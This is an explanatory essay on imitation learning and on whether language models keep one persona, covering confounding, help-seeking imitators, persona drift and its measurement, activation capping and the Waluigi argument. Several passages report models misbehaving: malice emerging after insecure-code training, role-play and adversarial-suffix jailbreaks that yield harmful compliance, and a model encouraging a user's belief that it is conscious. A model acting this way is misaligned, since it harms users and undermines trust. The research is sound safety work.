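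*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions and separates what the expert knew from disturbances that nobody saw. In its example, airline staff set prices using seasonal events that are missing from the data, while operating costs they don't know about also shift the final price. An imitator that treats both alike learns the wrong pricing rule. The method separates the two using history from before the present disturbance began. It needs no further access to the expert, but it can't recover what the expert knew. It also aims for the average of the actions the expert might have taken, which is a poor target if some experts pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

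*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies a related error, in which the misleading evidence comes from a sensor. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a maze from an expert who can see which way the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Imitators that used every sensor linked the compass reading to the expert's turns, and ran into walls when the wind changed. Across the tasks, they almost never succeeded. Two new methods that ignored the compass reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average. These methods require the designer to know which variables cause which, and the researchers built the misleading evidence into the tasks.

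Language models can also give too much weight to their own output. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that guesses that a paper's author is Maxwell, then treats its guess as evidence and repeats the name. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total and inserted mistakes into the models' earlier answers. More mistakes made the models less accurate at later steps, and larger models were no less affected. The models had all the numbers they needed, so one possible explanation is that they continued as a careless person would, which would be a mistake about character rather than knowledge. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

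The effect may also matter in ordinary conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how false beliefs spread between people and chatbots. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than either its mirroring of the user or its influence on the user.

### Asking a person when the models disagree

An imitator can ask for help instead of guessing. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that acts only as far as all plausible models of the demonstrator agree. Cohen's 2024 paper on KL penalties recommended this kind of help-seeking imitator.

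The system gives each model a weight and updates the weights only when the demonstrator chooses the action. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number. The system then follows this rule:

P(take action a without asking) = the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to a

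P(ask) = 1 − the sum of these probabilities over all actions

Suppose the plausible models are a bold driver and a careful one. The lowest probability either model gives is 0.1 for going and 0.1 for waiting, so the car asks with probability 0.8. If the person who answers is bold, the car goes with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, close to the bold driver's 0.9. With α = 0.01, the careful model stops being plausible once the person has gone three more times than they have waited. From then on, the car drives like a bold driver without asking.

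The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models. If that model starts with weight w, it always stays plausible with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the system never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. With A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities, over all time, is at most

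A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

This is finite, so asking becomes rare, although it may never stop. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator always in control, it stays unlikely with the imitator. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, this one doesn't require the environment to restart after a mistake.

They tested the system on an invented travel agency with three fussy clients. For each restaurant recommendation, an employee makes four yes/no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" to each choice with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and leaves if the recommendations so far clearly don't match those probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the system asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so the system asked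 for help on about 4% of those steps.

The system did far better than the theorem requires. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and about half a million equally weighted models, the bound above is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help predict how often such a system will ask. The models also included the true employee, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

### When the people who answer differ

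The theorem treats whoever answers as a single demonstrator. Suppose a different random driver answers each request, and half the drivers are bold and half careful. Together, their answers follow a policy of going with probability 0.5. If the system has a model of that policy, it will gradually settle on it and stop asking. It then acts as a blind redraw, because the mixture matches the probabilities of the answers exactly and no uncertainty about the policy remains. If the system has models only of bold and careful drivers, the true policy is missing and the guarantee no longer applies.

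The designer can avoid this by having the same person answer every request in an episode, or by recording who answered, as with Cohen's household numbers.

Private knowledge is harder to deal with because the guarantee about unlikely events requires an action to have the same effect whoever chooses it. In the prize-or-frog game, box 1 always contains the prize when the expert opens it, but only half the time when the system does. Suppose they play many games, with the prize placed at random each time. A model that opens either box with probability 1/2 describes the expert's choices perfectly, so the system eventually stops asking. It then finds the frog in half the games, which the expert never does.

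A more reliable solution is to remove the difference in knowledge before recording. According to *RAIL* (2026), an imitator can match its teacher if, given what the imitator sees, the teacher's actions don't depend on anything else the teacher sees. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general test, based on a causal diagram, for whether an imitator can match an expert despite hidden variables. When the teacher is a machine, developers can train it to be easier to imitate. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) does this for teachers that have information the student lacks, such as the location of a goal.

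Designers can sometimes control what human drivers know, even though they can't retrain them. If the car won't have a forecast, designers can record at least some drives by people who haven't heard one, either in a simulator or at safe speeds. Those recordings would show what bold and careful drivers do when they don't know whether the road is icy. Without them, the combined procedure would have to rely on guesses about that behavior.

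## Whether a language model stays in one character

Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, mostly without labels showing who wrote what. A model produces text one token at a time, so each token is a step and a whole text or conversation is an episode. The text presents a persona, a character with traits, views and a claimed past, even though the model never explicitly chooses a writer to imitate. That persona may last the whole conversation or change partway through.

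### Why an ideal model writes like one person

Developers first train a language model to predict each token of existing text from all the text before it. Engineers call the result a base model. Since the training task includes the whole history, a perfect base model would learn the history-based draw. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as

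p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

where u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is a possible speaker, including that speaker's mood, beliefs and goals. The integral adds over all possible speakers.

The factor p(z | c) is the weight of each writer given the text so far. Sampling from this mixture token by token gives every complete text the same probability as choosing one writer at the start and sampling the whole text from that writer, by the same cancellation that makes the history-based draw match the fixed draw. If a text begins with its writer saying she has never been abroad, an ideal model would then describe her childhood in Rome only as often as real writers contradict themselves in that way.

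Kang and colleagues tested how well language models have learned how people talk, using seven base models and five collections of conversations. A model that has learned this should give human replies about the same probability, on average, as the replies it generates itself. The base models nearly did, but versions of the same models that developers had trained further as assistants gave their own replies a very high probability and human replies a much lower one. The test covers one reply at a time, so a model could pass it and still lose track of the speaker in a long conversation, which Kang and colleagues warn base models may do.

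An ideal model keeps imitating the same writer, but it may not stay in one character. A novelist writes the lines of both hero and villain, and may reveal in the last chapter that the kindly uncle was the murderer. A model that imitates this novelist perfectly will sometimes do the same. So if a chatbot's persona suddenly changes, the model may still be imitating one writer whose story includes that change.

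### A range of characters that narrows

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot built on a language model maintains a distribution of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues, rather than having one role fixed in advance. In their view, it is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a part.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the person gives up, it names an object that fits all the answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

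For a single whole conversation, this account and the fixed draw predict the same thing, because the narrowing distribution is p(z | c). Their predictions differ only when someone continues the same opening more than once. If eight objects still fit the answers and are equally likely, a player who had picked one would name it every time, while the chatbot would name the same object in two attempts only one time in eight.

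A designer can therefore ignore the difference in an application that runs each conversation once, but not in one that regenerates replies or explores several branches. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a designer can easily make the chatbot commit to an object by having it write the object down in a monologue that the user can't see. This works only while the monologue stays in the text the model receives.

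### Losing the history

A model can process only a limited amount of text, called its context, and applications often drop or summarize the oldest part of a long conversation. Suppose a persona said at the start that her name was Maria, and that message is no longer in the context. The weights on the possible characters then depend only on the remaining text, which Tom could have written just as well. The model can still infer traits that show in every sentence, such as formality, from recent text, but it loses a fact that came up only once in the removed text unless the summary includes it.

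Separate calls to the model also fail to stay in one character, and they do so from the beginning. Suppose a researcher wants to simulate a 45-year-old nurse who has been prescribed a daily pill, and that half of such nurses always take it and half never do. If the researcher asks about each day of the week in a separate call, with only the short description as context, each call draws a new nurse. The simulated nurse takes the pill on half of all days, which matches the real average. But she takes it on all seven days in only 1 week out of 128, while half of real nurses take it every day.

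A few traits describe a large group of people, so two independent runs can continue as different members of that group. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error by the model. They recommend adding each new trait to the context before asking the next question, which means the questions have to run one after another instead of in parallel. Another method is to begin every call with a long life story, detailed enough to fit roughly one person. The story takes up context in every call, and answers can still differ between calls when the story has no bearing on the question.

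### Temperature and truncated sampling

The match with a single writer also requires the application to sample tokens with the probabilities the model gives them. Most applications change these probabilities. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest.

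Suppose two writers, one polite and one rough, produced equal numbers of texts. The polite writer swears in 5% of sentences and the rough writer in 40%. For simplicity, each sentence is one step with two options, swearing or not. At the first sentence, the mixture's probability of swearing is 0.225. Each clean sentence then multiplies the odds that the writer is the polite one by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6.

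| Sampling method | Chance that ten sentences contain no swearing |
|---|---|
| Unchanged probabilities | 30% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 47% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 80% |
| Temperature near zero | 100% |

With top-p sampling, a generated text that starts with four clean sentences will never contain swearing, because the probability of swearing in the next sentence has fallen to 9.8% and the sampler discards it. Real texts sometimes contain swearing after such a start, since 13% of the rough writer's texts begin with four clean sentences.

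After ten sentences without swearing in a real text, the odds are 99 to 1 that the writer is polite. At a temperature near zero, the same inference is wrong because the sampler removed the swearing, yet the model's predictions still shift toward the polite writer. Low temperature therefore makes the text more consistent rather than making the model switch between writers, but the text is politer than either writer's would be.

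Low temperature does not reliably select the most common kind of writer. Suppose 60% of letters come from formal writers, who divide equally between three opening words, and 40% come from informal writers, who all begin with "Hi". Each formal opening has a probability of 0.2, so at a temperature near zero every letter starts with "Hi" and continues informally. The same concentration on the most common choice helped the chess models that played better at low temperature, because the players they imitated had good moves in common.

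A designer who wants each kind of writer to appear as often as in the data can leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but the model will then sometimes produce the rare nonsense that truncation removes. The designer can instead draw the writer first, in the right proportions, describe that writer in the context, and then lower the temperature. This keeps the proportions right, but each writer loses their rarer habits.

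### Training towards one assistant

After the first stage of training, developers of commercial chatbots deliberately move the model away from the mixture of writers by training it further to answer as a helpful assistant. This stage is called post-training. According to Kang and colleagues, it makes the personality in z largely independent of the context. The same character should then appear in every conversation.

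In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already produce. They call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the model that generates it, much as a fictional character is distinct from its author. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that reply.

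This explains some puzzling results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, and the models went on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who quietly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the models more likely to imitate malicious characters. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user's message asked for insecure code, because writing it no longer suggested malice. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might.

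Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. People rarely change their minds like this about simple sums. Marks and colleagues suspect the model tried and failed to combine two traits: a habit of answering "No" to apparent trick questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic. If the theory allows explanations like this, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the theory is.

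*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside the networks. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the networks' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token. They subtracted the average activity during role-play from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely the model's current persona resembles its default one.

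Pushing the models' activity away from the Assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. In two base models, pushing towards the Assistant end produced more speakers with supportive jobs, such as therapists and consultants. So the Assistant seems to build on helpful people the base models could already imitate.

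Simulating a population takes more than one character. Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model chooses one without editing it. This gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. But the assistant model ranks candidates one step at a time, so its effects multiply over a conversation. If it picks from eight candidates each time, a particular ten-reply conversation can become up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely as under the base model. If it tends to choose sensible replies, the simulation could gradually lose its less sensible people.

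### Early measurements of drift

Researchers call a chatbot's gradual departure from its assigned character "persona drift". Li, Liu and colleagues (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024) measured it by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, such as to always reply in French. The 100 prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

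To test a chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced the message it had received in that round with a test question and scored the new answer with a short computer program. They averaged the results over 200 conversations. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less over the eight rounds and gradually began to follow its partner's.

Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In the part of a smaller model that they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They acknowledge that this shows only that the two declines happen together.

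They then compared three remedies:

- Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked best late in the conversation, but it used up a substantial part of the context.
- Running the model with and without the prompt, and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions, worked very well in the first round and poorly later. It also requires running the model twice.
- Their own method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. It worked best early in the conversation.

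All three methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, and stronger versions lowered it more. For the same drop in score, split-softmax kept the model following its instructions at least as well as the other two did.

Most of these prompts set rules and don't describe people. Some of the drift towards the partner could be an accurate imitation of how people adapt to each other, since a French speaker who starts talking to an English speaker may well change languages. Either way, the drift breaks an instruction that says "always".

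### Training simulated people to be consistent

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies models playing a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient seeking help with their mental health. Simulated patients are known to recover from depression after a few friendly sentences, which makes them unsuitable for training therapists.

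They used three measures, each with another language model as the judge. The first is the share of lines that fit the assigned persona. The second is the share of lines that contradict no earlier line. For the third, the judge answers questions about the persona from the conversation so far and checks whether the answers match the original description. For each task they generated about 800 conversations per model, of 10 to 60 turns each. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the improvement after training.

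| Simulated person | Lines that fit the persona | Lines that contradict no earlier line | Relative increase in lines that fit, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 62% | 99% | 58.5% |
| Student | 82% | 80% | 20.6% |
| Patient | 66% | 68% | 37.6% |

The chat partner almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit the person it was supposed to be, as one would expect if the model stayed in one character but had picked the wrong one. The student and the patient contradicted their own earlier lines much more often, so they were not staying in one character.

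The model was trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded by the judge for each line that fit the persona. The improvements would raise the three roles from the starting scores in the table to about 98%, 99% and 90%. The scores stayed high in longer conversations. Training the model to copy the existing conversations helped less.

The judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time on average. It agreed only half the time on the question-and-answer measure for casual conversation, so those scores are weak evidence.

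Besides taking computing time, the method may penalize justified changes. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge this, since real people change their minds and some patients do feel better by the end of a session. If 20% of real patients cheered up during a conversation, a model whose simulated patients never did would get a perfect score but imitate real patients poorly. It would be better for simulated patients to change as often as real ones, and for the same reasons.

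### When the Assistant drifts

A model can also drift from its default character, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

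The user's latest message mattered most. Its content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. If a persona built up gradually, the message would explain more of the movement than of the position. In this respect the models behaved more like a state-based draw, with the latest message as the state, than like a persistent character. The evidence is confounded, because each user message also depends on the conversation before it.

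A model's character may not stay stable in much longer coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) took a real coding session of 1,242 turns and asked 25 test questions at each of 12 points. At one of these points, a model with the session in its context chose Python when asked for a preference, while the same model said it had none after neutral filler text. Across 23 models, the average gap between session and filler ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points on the judge's scale, so some models drifted noticeably and others not at all.

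The drift often appeared early and did not grow steadily, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the prompt slowly loses its influence. It also persisted after compaction, in which the application replaces earlier text with a summary. Dropping old messages can therefore remove a persona's name but leave its changed manner in place.

Lu and colleagues tried to stop drift with activation capping. If h is the network's activity at some layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a threshold, they replace h with

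h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies towards the Assistant end. If this value is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, the formula leaves it unchanged. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Users can get a model to comply with harmful requests by having it play a suitable role. Without capping, this worked between 65% and 89% of the time. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. These results come from the best settings the researchers found, so capping would probably work somewhat less well on new problems. It also requires access to the network's internals, and it can keep a model only in the Assistant character. A designer would need a different direction to keep a simulated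 Maria from turning into Tom.

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a single trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start from a description of the trait, collect the network's activity on replies with and without it, and take the difference between the two averages. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, and measuring how strongly the trait is present gives an early warning of drift. A designer needs a separate vector for each trait and has to know in advance which traits matter. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes the company's efforts to shape its models' character as more of an art than a science.

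### One bad line

The history-based draw keeps a character stable by treating everything in the text as evidence about who is writing. The drawback is that one harmful line makes another much more likely. Suppose 1% of characters are bad, and a bad character writes a harmful line half the time, while a good one does so once in 1,000 lines. The first line is harmful with probability 0.6%. After one harmful line, the odds are about five to one that the character is bad, and the next line is harmful with probability 42%.

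If the harmful line came from a character drawn from the population, this is correct, and conversations go badly no more often than they do among people. But the sampler may instead have picked an unlikely token, or an attacker may have dictated the first words of the reply. Marks and colleagues discuss attacks that add a string of apparent gibberish to a request, chosen so that the reply will begin with something like "Sure, here's". After that opening, the most plausible continuation is to comply, and the model usually does.

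Harmless lines offset a harmful one slowly. In the example, one harmful line multiplies the odds of a bad character by 500, while each harmless line only halves them, so it takes nine harmless lines in a row to bring the odds back to where they started. A developer can recover faster by removing the harmful line from the context, if something detects it, but this also discards the evidence when the character really is bad.

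### The Waluigi argument

A 2023 forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argues that because of this asymmetry, a model that takes on a bad character tends to stay in it. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, in which Waluigi is the wicked counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. The post makes two claims, which a later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, separates.

One claim is that training a chatbot to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Texts that state a rule often show someone breaking it later. Stories with a hero usually have a villain with the opposite traits. Once a model has a detailed description of a character, reversing it takes little extra information. Persona vectors fit this last point, since a single direction can strengthen or suppress a trait.

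The other claim is that a chatbot that turns bad will stay bad. Polite lines never rule out a bad character, since it may be pretending to be good, but one openly hostile line permanently rules out a good character, since a good character never pretends to be bad. The post concludes that if there is some chance of a hostile line at every step, every long enough conversation ends with a bad character. As evidence, it cites conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and did not become polite again.

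Commenters found a mistake in this reasoning. Suppose a good character always writes A, a bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and each is equally likely at the start. Every A doubles the odds that the character is good, so the chance that the next letter is B keeps shrinking. Over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the chance that the character was bad from the start, so an ideal model doesn't turn good characters into bad ones.

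Other commenters replied that real models have a limited context. If the model sees only the last ten lines, the weight of the bad character never falls below 1 in 1,025, so each line has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, and a B will eventually appear. If the bad character writes only B after its first B, the context will always contain a B from then on, and the model can never return to the good character.

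This reply depends heavily on its last assumption. If the bad character instead keeps writing A and B equally often, it will eventually write ten A's in a row by chance, which takes 2,046 lines on average. The last B then drops out of the context, and the good character's weight returns to 1,024 in 1,025. The model takes about as long to leave the bad character as it took to reach it, and over a very long conversation it spends about half its time with each. Forgetting therefore lets the model switch characters in both directions, unless bad characters, once exposed, stay openly bad, in which case the model cannot leave the bad character.

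The length of the context also matters. With 100 lines in view instead of ten, the first B would take about 10³⁰ lines to appear. Modern contexts hold far more than 100 lines, so forgetting could be a problem only if models use that text poorly. The measurements of drift suggest they may.

The post's author accepted the commenters' mathematics and gave up the claim that the change is inevitable, but still expected that the weight of a good character could grow only slowly, while a bad one could take over in a single token. Whether this is true depends on what people write. In stories, good characters probably turn out to be wicked more often than wicked ones reform, but in ordinary conversations plenty of people lose their temper and then apologize.

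The research on insecure code supports part of the argument. Inside one of the models that became malicious, researchers found a pattern of activity that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Bad characters are therefore already in the model, and a small change can bring them out. But the change in this research was further training, which altered the network and is much more lasting than a bad line in one conversation.

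Evidence from conversations mostly counts against a trap. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The model's activity moved back to the normal range for the Assistant, and when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half the attempts. It had answered the earlier harmful requests every time. This is only one conversation with one model, and the recovery was incomplete, but if the strong trap argument were right, the model shouldn't have recovered at all.

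Other work also suggests that models drift most strongly towards their trained default character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites findings that models gradually stop following a user's restrictions and return to their usual way of answering. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. A simulated criminal or depressed patient may therefore be harder to sustain than a helpful assistant.

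Some conversations do stay bad, as in another of Lu and colleagues' examples, where a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. The model came to agree, called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and remained far from the Assistant even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. The user kept pushing in the same direction, so the model may have been following each new message rather than stuck in a character. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model answered more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

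## Testing whether a sampler holds one person

A single transcript rarely shows whether a system imitated the same person throughout, so a tester has to run the system many times and compare whole episodes with those of real people. The simplest checks require only a record of what the system did, while more demanding ones require the model's probabilities or repeated surveys of the same individuals.

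### Adding up each episode

The simplest check is to count the "go"s in each drive and measure how much the count varies between drives. Suppose each drive has ten identical junctions, and half the drivers are bold (they go with probability 0.9) and half are careful (0.1). If the car imitates one driver for the whole drive, it goes 9 times on average when that driver is bold and once when the driver is careful. Both averages are 4 away from the overall mean of 5, which contributes 4² = 16 to the variance. Chance variation within a drive adds 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9, for a total of 16.9. If the car picks a new driver at every junction, the variance is only 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

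Whether the sampler holds one person for the whole drive or draws a fresh person at each junction, the car goes at each junction half the time and the mean total is 5, so no score computed one junction at a time can detect the difference. About 20 drives are enough to see it in the variance of the totals. The estimated variance would typically be within about 2 of 16.9 if the sampler holds one person, and within about 0.8 of 2.5 if it draws a fresh person at each junction.

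The gap comes from the way a driver's actions go together:

variance of the total = sum of the variances at each step + sum of the covariances between different steps

The first sum is 2.5 for both cars. The second is 14.4 if the car keeps its driver and zero if it doesn't.

The variance of the car's totals should match the variance among real people. A car that chooses at random once and then copies its last action has a variance of 25, which is too high. Totals also vary more if gaps are longer on some days, because every driver goes more often on those days. This happens even if the car imitates a new driver at each step, so the tester should replay the same gaps on every drive.

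### Repeated choices in economics

Economists face the same problem when they ask one household to make several choices. Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, studied households choosing appliances under programmes that offered rebates or loans on efficient models. Their method, mixed logit, lets tastes differ between households and accounts for the similarity among one household's choices. An economist can calculate the probability of a person's choices with tastes held constant, as in the fixed draw, or redrawn for every choice, as in the blind redraw, and see which makes the observed choices more probable. A drive with nine "go"s and then a "wait" has a probability of about 0.019 if the car keeps its driver and 0.00098 if it doesn't, a ratio of about 20 to 1 in favour of a single driver. A tester can fit both models to the system's drives and to people's drives,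 and check whether the fixed draw fits better by a similar margin in both.

In *Model fit vs prediction performance*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) call the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities "choice consistency". Their example has two types of people whose probabilities match those of the bold and careful drivers.

In all fourteen of their models, across two datasets, consistency accounted for more than 90% of the improvement in fit from letting tastes vary. This improvement was of little use for predicting single choices by people the model hadn't seen. In one dataset, a mixed logit fitted much better than a model that gave everybody the same tastes, but it assigned new people's actual choices an average probability of 0.739, against 0.778 for the simpler model. A developer who ranks imitators by their accuracy on separate actions could therefore reject the one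 that best reproduces how people's actions go together.

A simpler version of the test is to predict the last action of an episode from the earlier ones. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, used survey data in which each customer chose between four electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times. They set aside each customer's last choice and predicted it far more accurately when they used that customer's earlier choices. In the driver example, knowing what the car did at nine earlier junctions raises the average probability given to its actual next action from 0.5 to about 0.82, but only if the same driver has stayed in the car.

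Short episodes reveal little about the person. Revelt and Train simulated customers with known tastes, then estimated those tastes from the customers' choices. The average error was 0.8 with no observed choices, about 0.72 with one, 0.45 with ten and 0.25 with fifty.

With these models, a driver who copies their last action can look bold or careful. Real tastes also shift a little from one occasion to the next. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) describes an intermediate model in which tastes on each occasion vary around a person's stable tastes. Economists seldom use such models because they are hard to estimate. Hess and van Cranenburgh show that assuming constant tastes instead can give a wrong estimate of how much people differ.

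### Secret numbers and words

A more direct test for a language model is to ask it to think of something without saying it, then ask questions about it. Asking a persona for her name twice is a weaker test, because the first answer stays in the text and the model only has to copy it.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on in separate conversations, 200 times for each number. For anyone who picks a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they almost always said no. Three models had sums near 1, but for one of them, a version of GPT-4o, this seems to have been luck, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost zero when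 it was 1 to 40.

A sum other than 1 shows that the model doesn't answer as honest people would. The test can't show that the model keeps a number, because each conversation contained only one question. A system that imitated a new person for every question would also get a sum of 1.

Asking about all ten numbers in the same conversation would distinguish a system that keeps one person from one that redraws the person for every question. Someone who has picked a number says yes exactly once. If each number is equally popular, the second kind of system also says yes once on average, but it says yes exactly once in only 39% of conversations. The variance of the number of yeses is 0 if the person stays the same and 0.9 if the person is redrawn. Keeping one person lowers the variance here but raised it at the junctions, which is another reason to compare the system with people rather than with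 a fixed idea of consistency.

In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked many questions in one conversation. They told the model to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game stopped early if no object on their list of 60 fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after about 41 questions on average and never answered all 250. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 in 13.5% of games.

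The researchers blame the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still reached the end in only 27.5% of games. Most of its failures must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

### Branching one conversation

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* uses a stricter test. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word for a game of Hangman, or play a patient with a secret illness while the other player asked about symptoms. After four turns they copied the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the conversation so far. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and denied the other candidates. The table gives the range of pass rates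 over four open models, with 50 games for each.

| What the model can see | Hangman | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a short private note that it rewrites every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A model can score low in the first row without contradicting itself in ordinary games. Suppose five words are equally likely, and an ideal history-based draw answers separately in each branch. It confirms the revealed word with probability 1/5 and denies all four others with probability (4/5)⁴, so it passes about 8% of the time. Yet its answers within any one branch would be as consistent as a person's, so the test is too strict for applications that run each conversation once.

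Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no model whose only input is the conversation can always pass. If two words still fit, some question has a different right answer for each. The model's input is the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it gives each answer with the same probability in both cases and can't always be right in both. The proof doesn't apply to a model with a private note, since the note differs between the two cases. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the saved reasoning.

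### Order and drift

A tester who can read a model's probabilities can check whether it predicts as though one hidden cause lay behind the whole sequence. A sequence is exchangeable if changing the order doesn't change its probability. In the driver example, "go, go, wait" and "wait, go, go" each have a probability of 0.045. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence can continue forever and is exchangeable at every length, it has the same probabilities as one produced by drawing a hidden cause once and then drawing every item independently, given that cause.

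Exchangeability implies the martingale condition, which is easier to test:

P(next item is x | history) = P(item k steps later is x | history)

The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. After one "go", the chance of another is 0.82. If the car goes again, the chance of "go" at the following junction rises to 0.89, and if it waits, the chance falls to 0.5. The average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82, which matches the original prediction. *Martingale Score* (2025) puts the idea in terms of beliefs. Nobody should be able to predict from a belief alone which way it will move next.

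*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that checking that the order of past items makes no difference isn't enough. A car that goes with probability 0.5 at the first junction, 0.6 at the second and 0.7 at the third, whatever has happened before, would pass this check even though its behaviour drifts.

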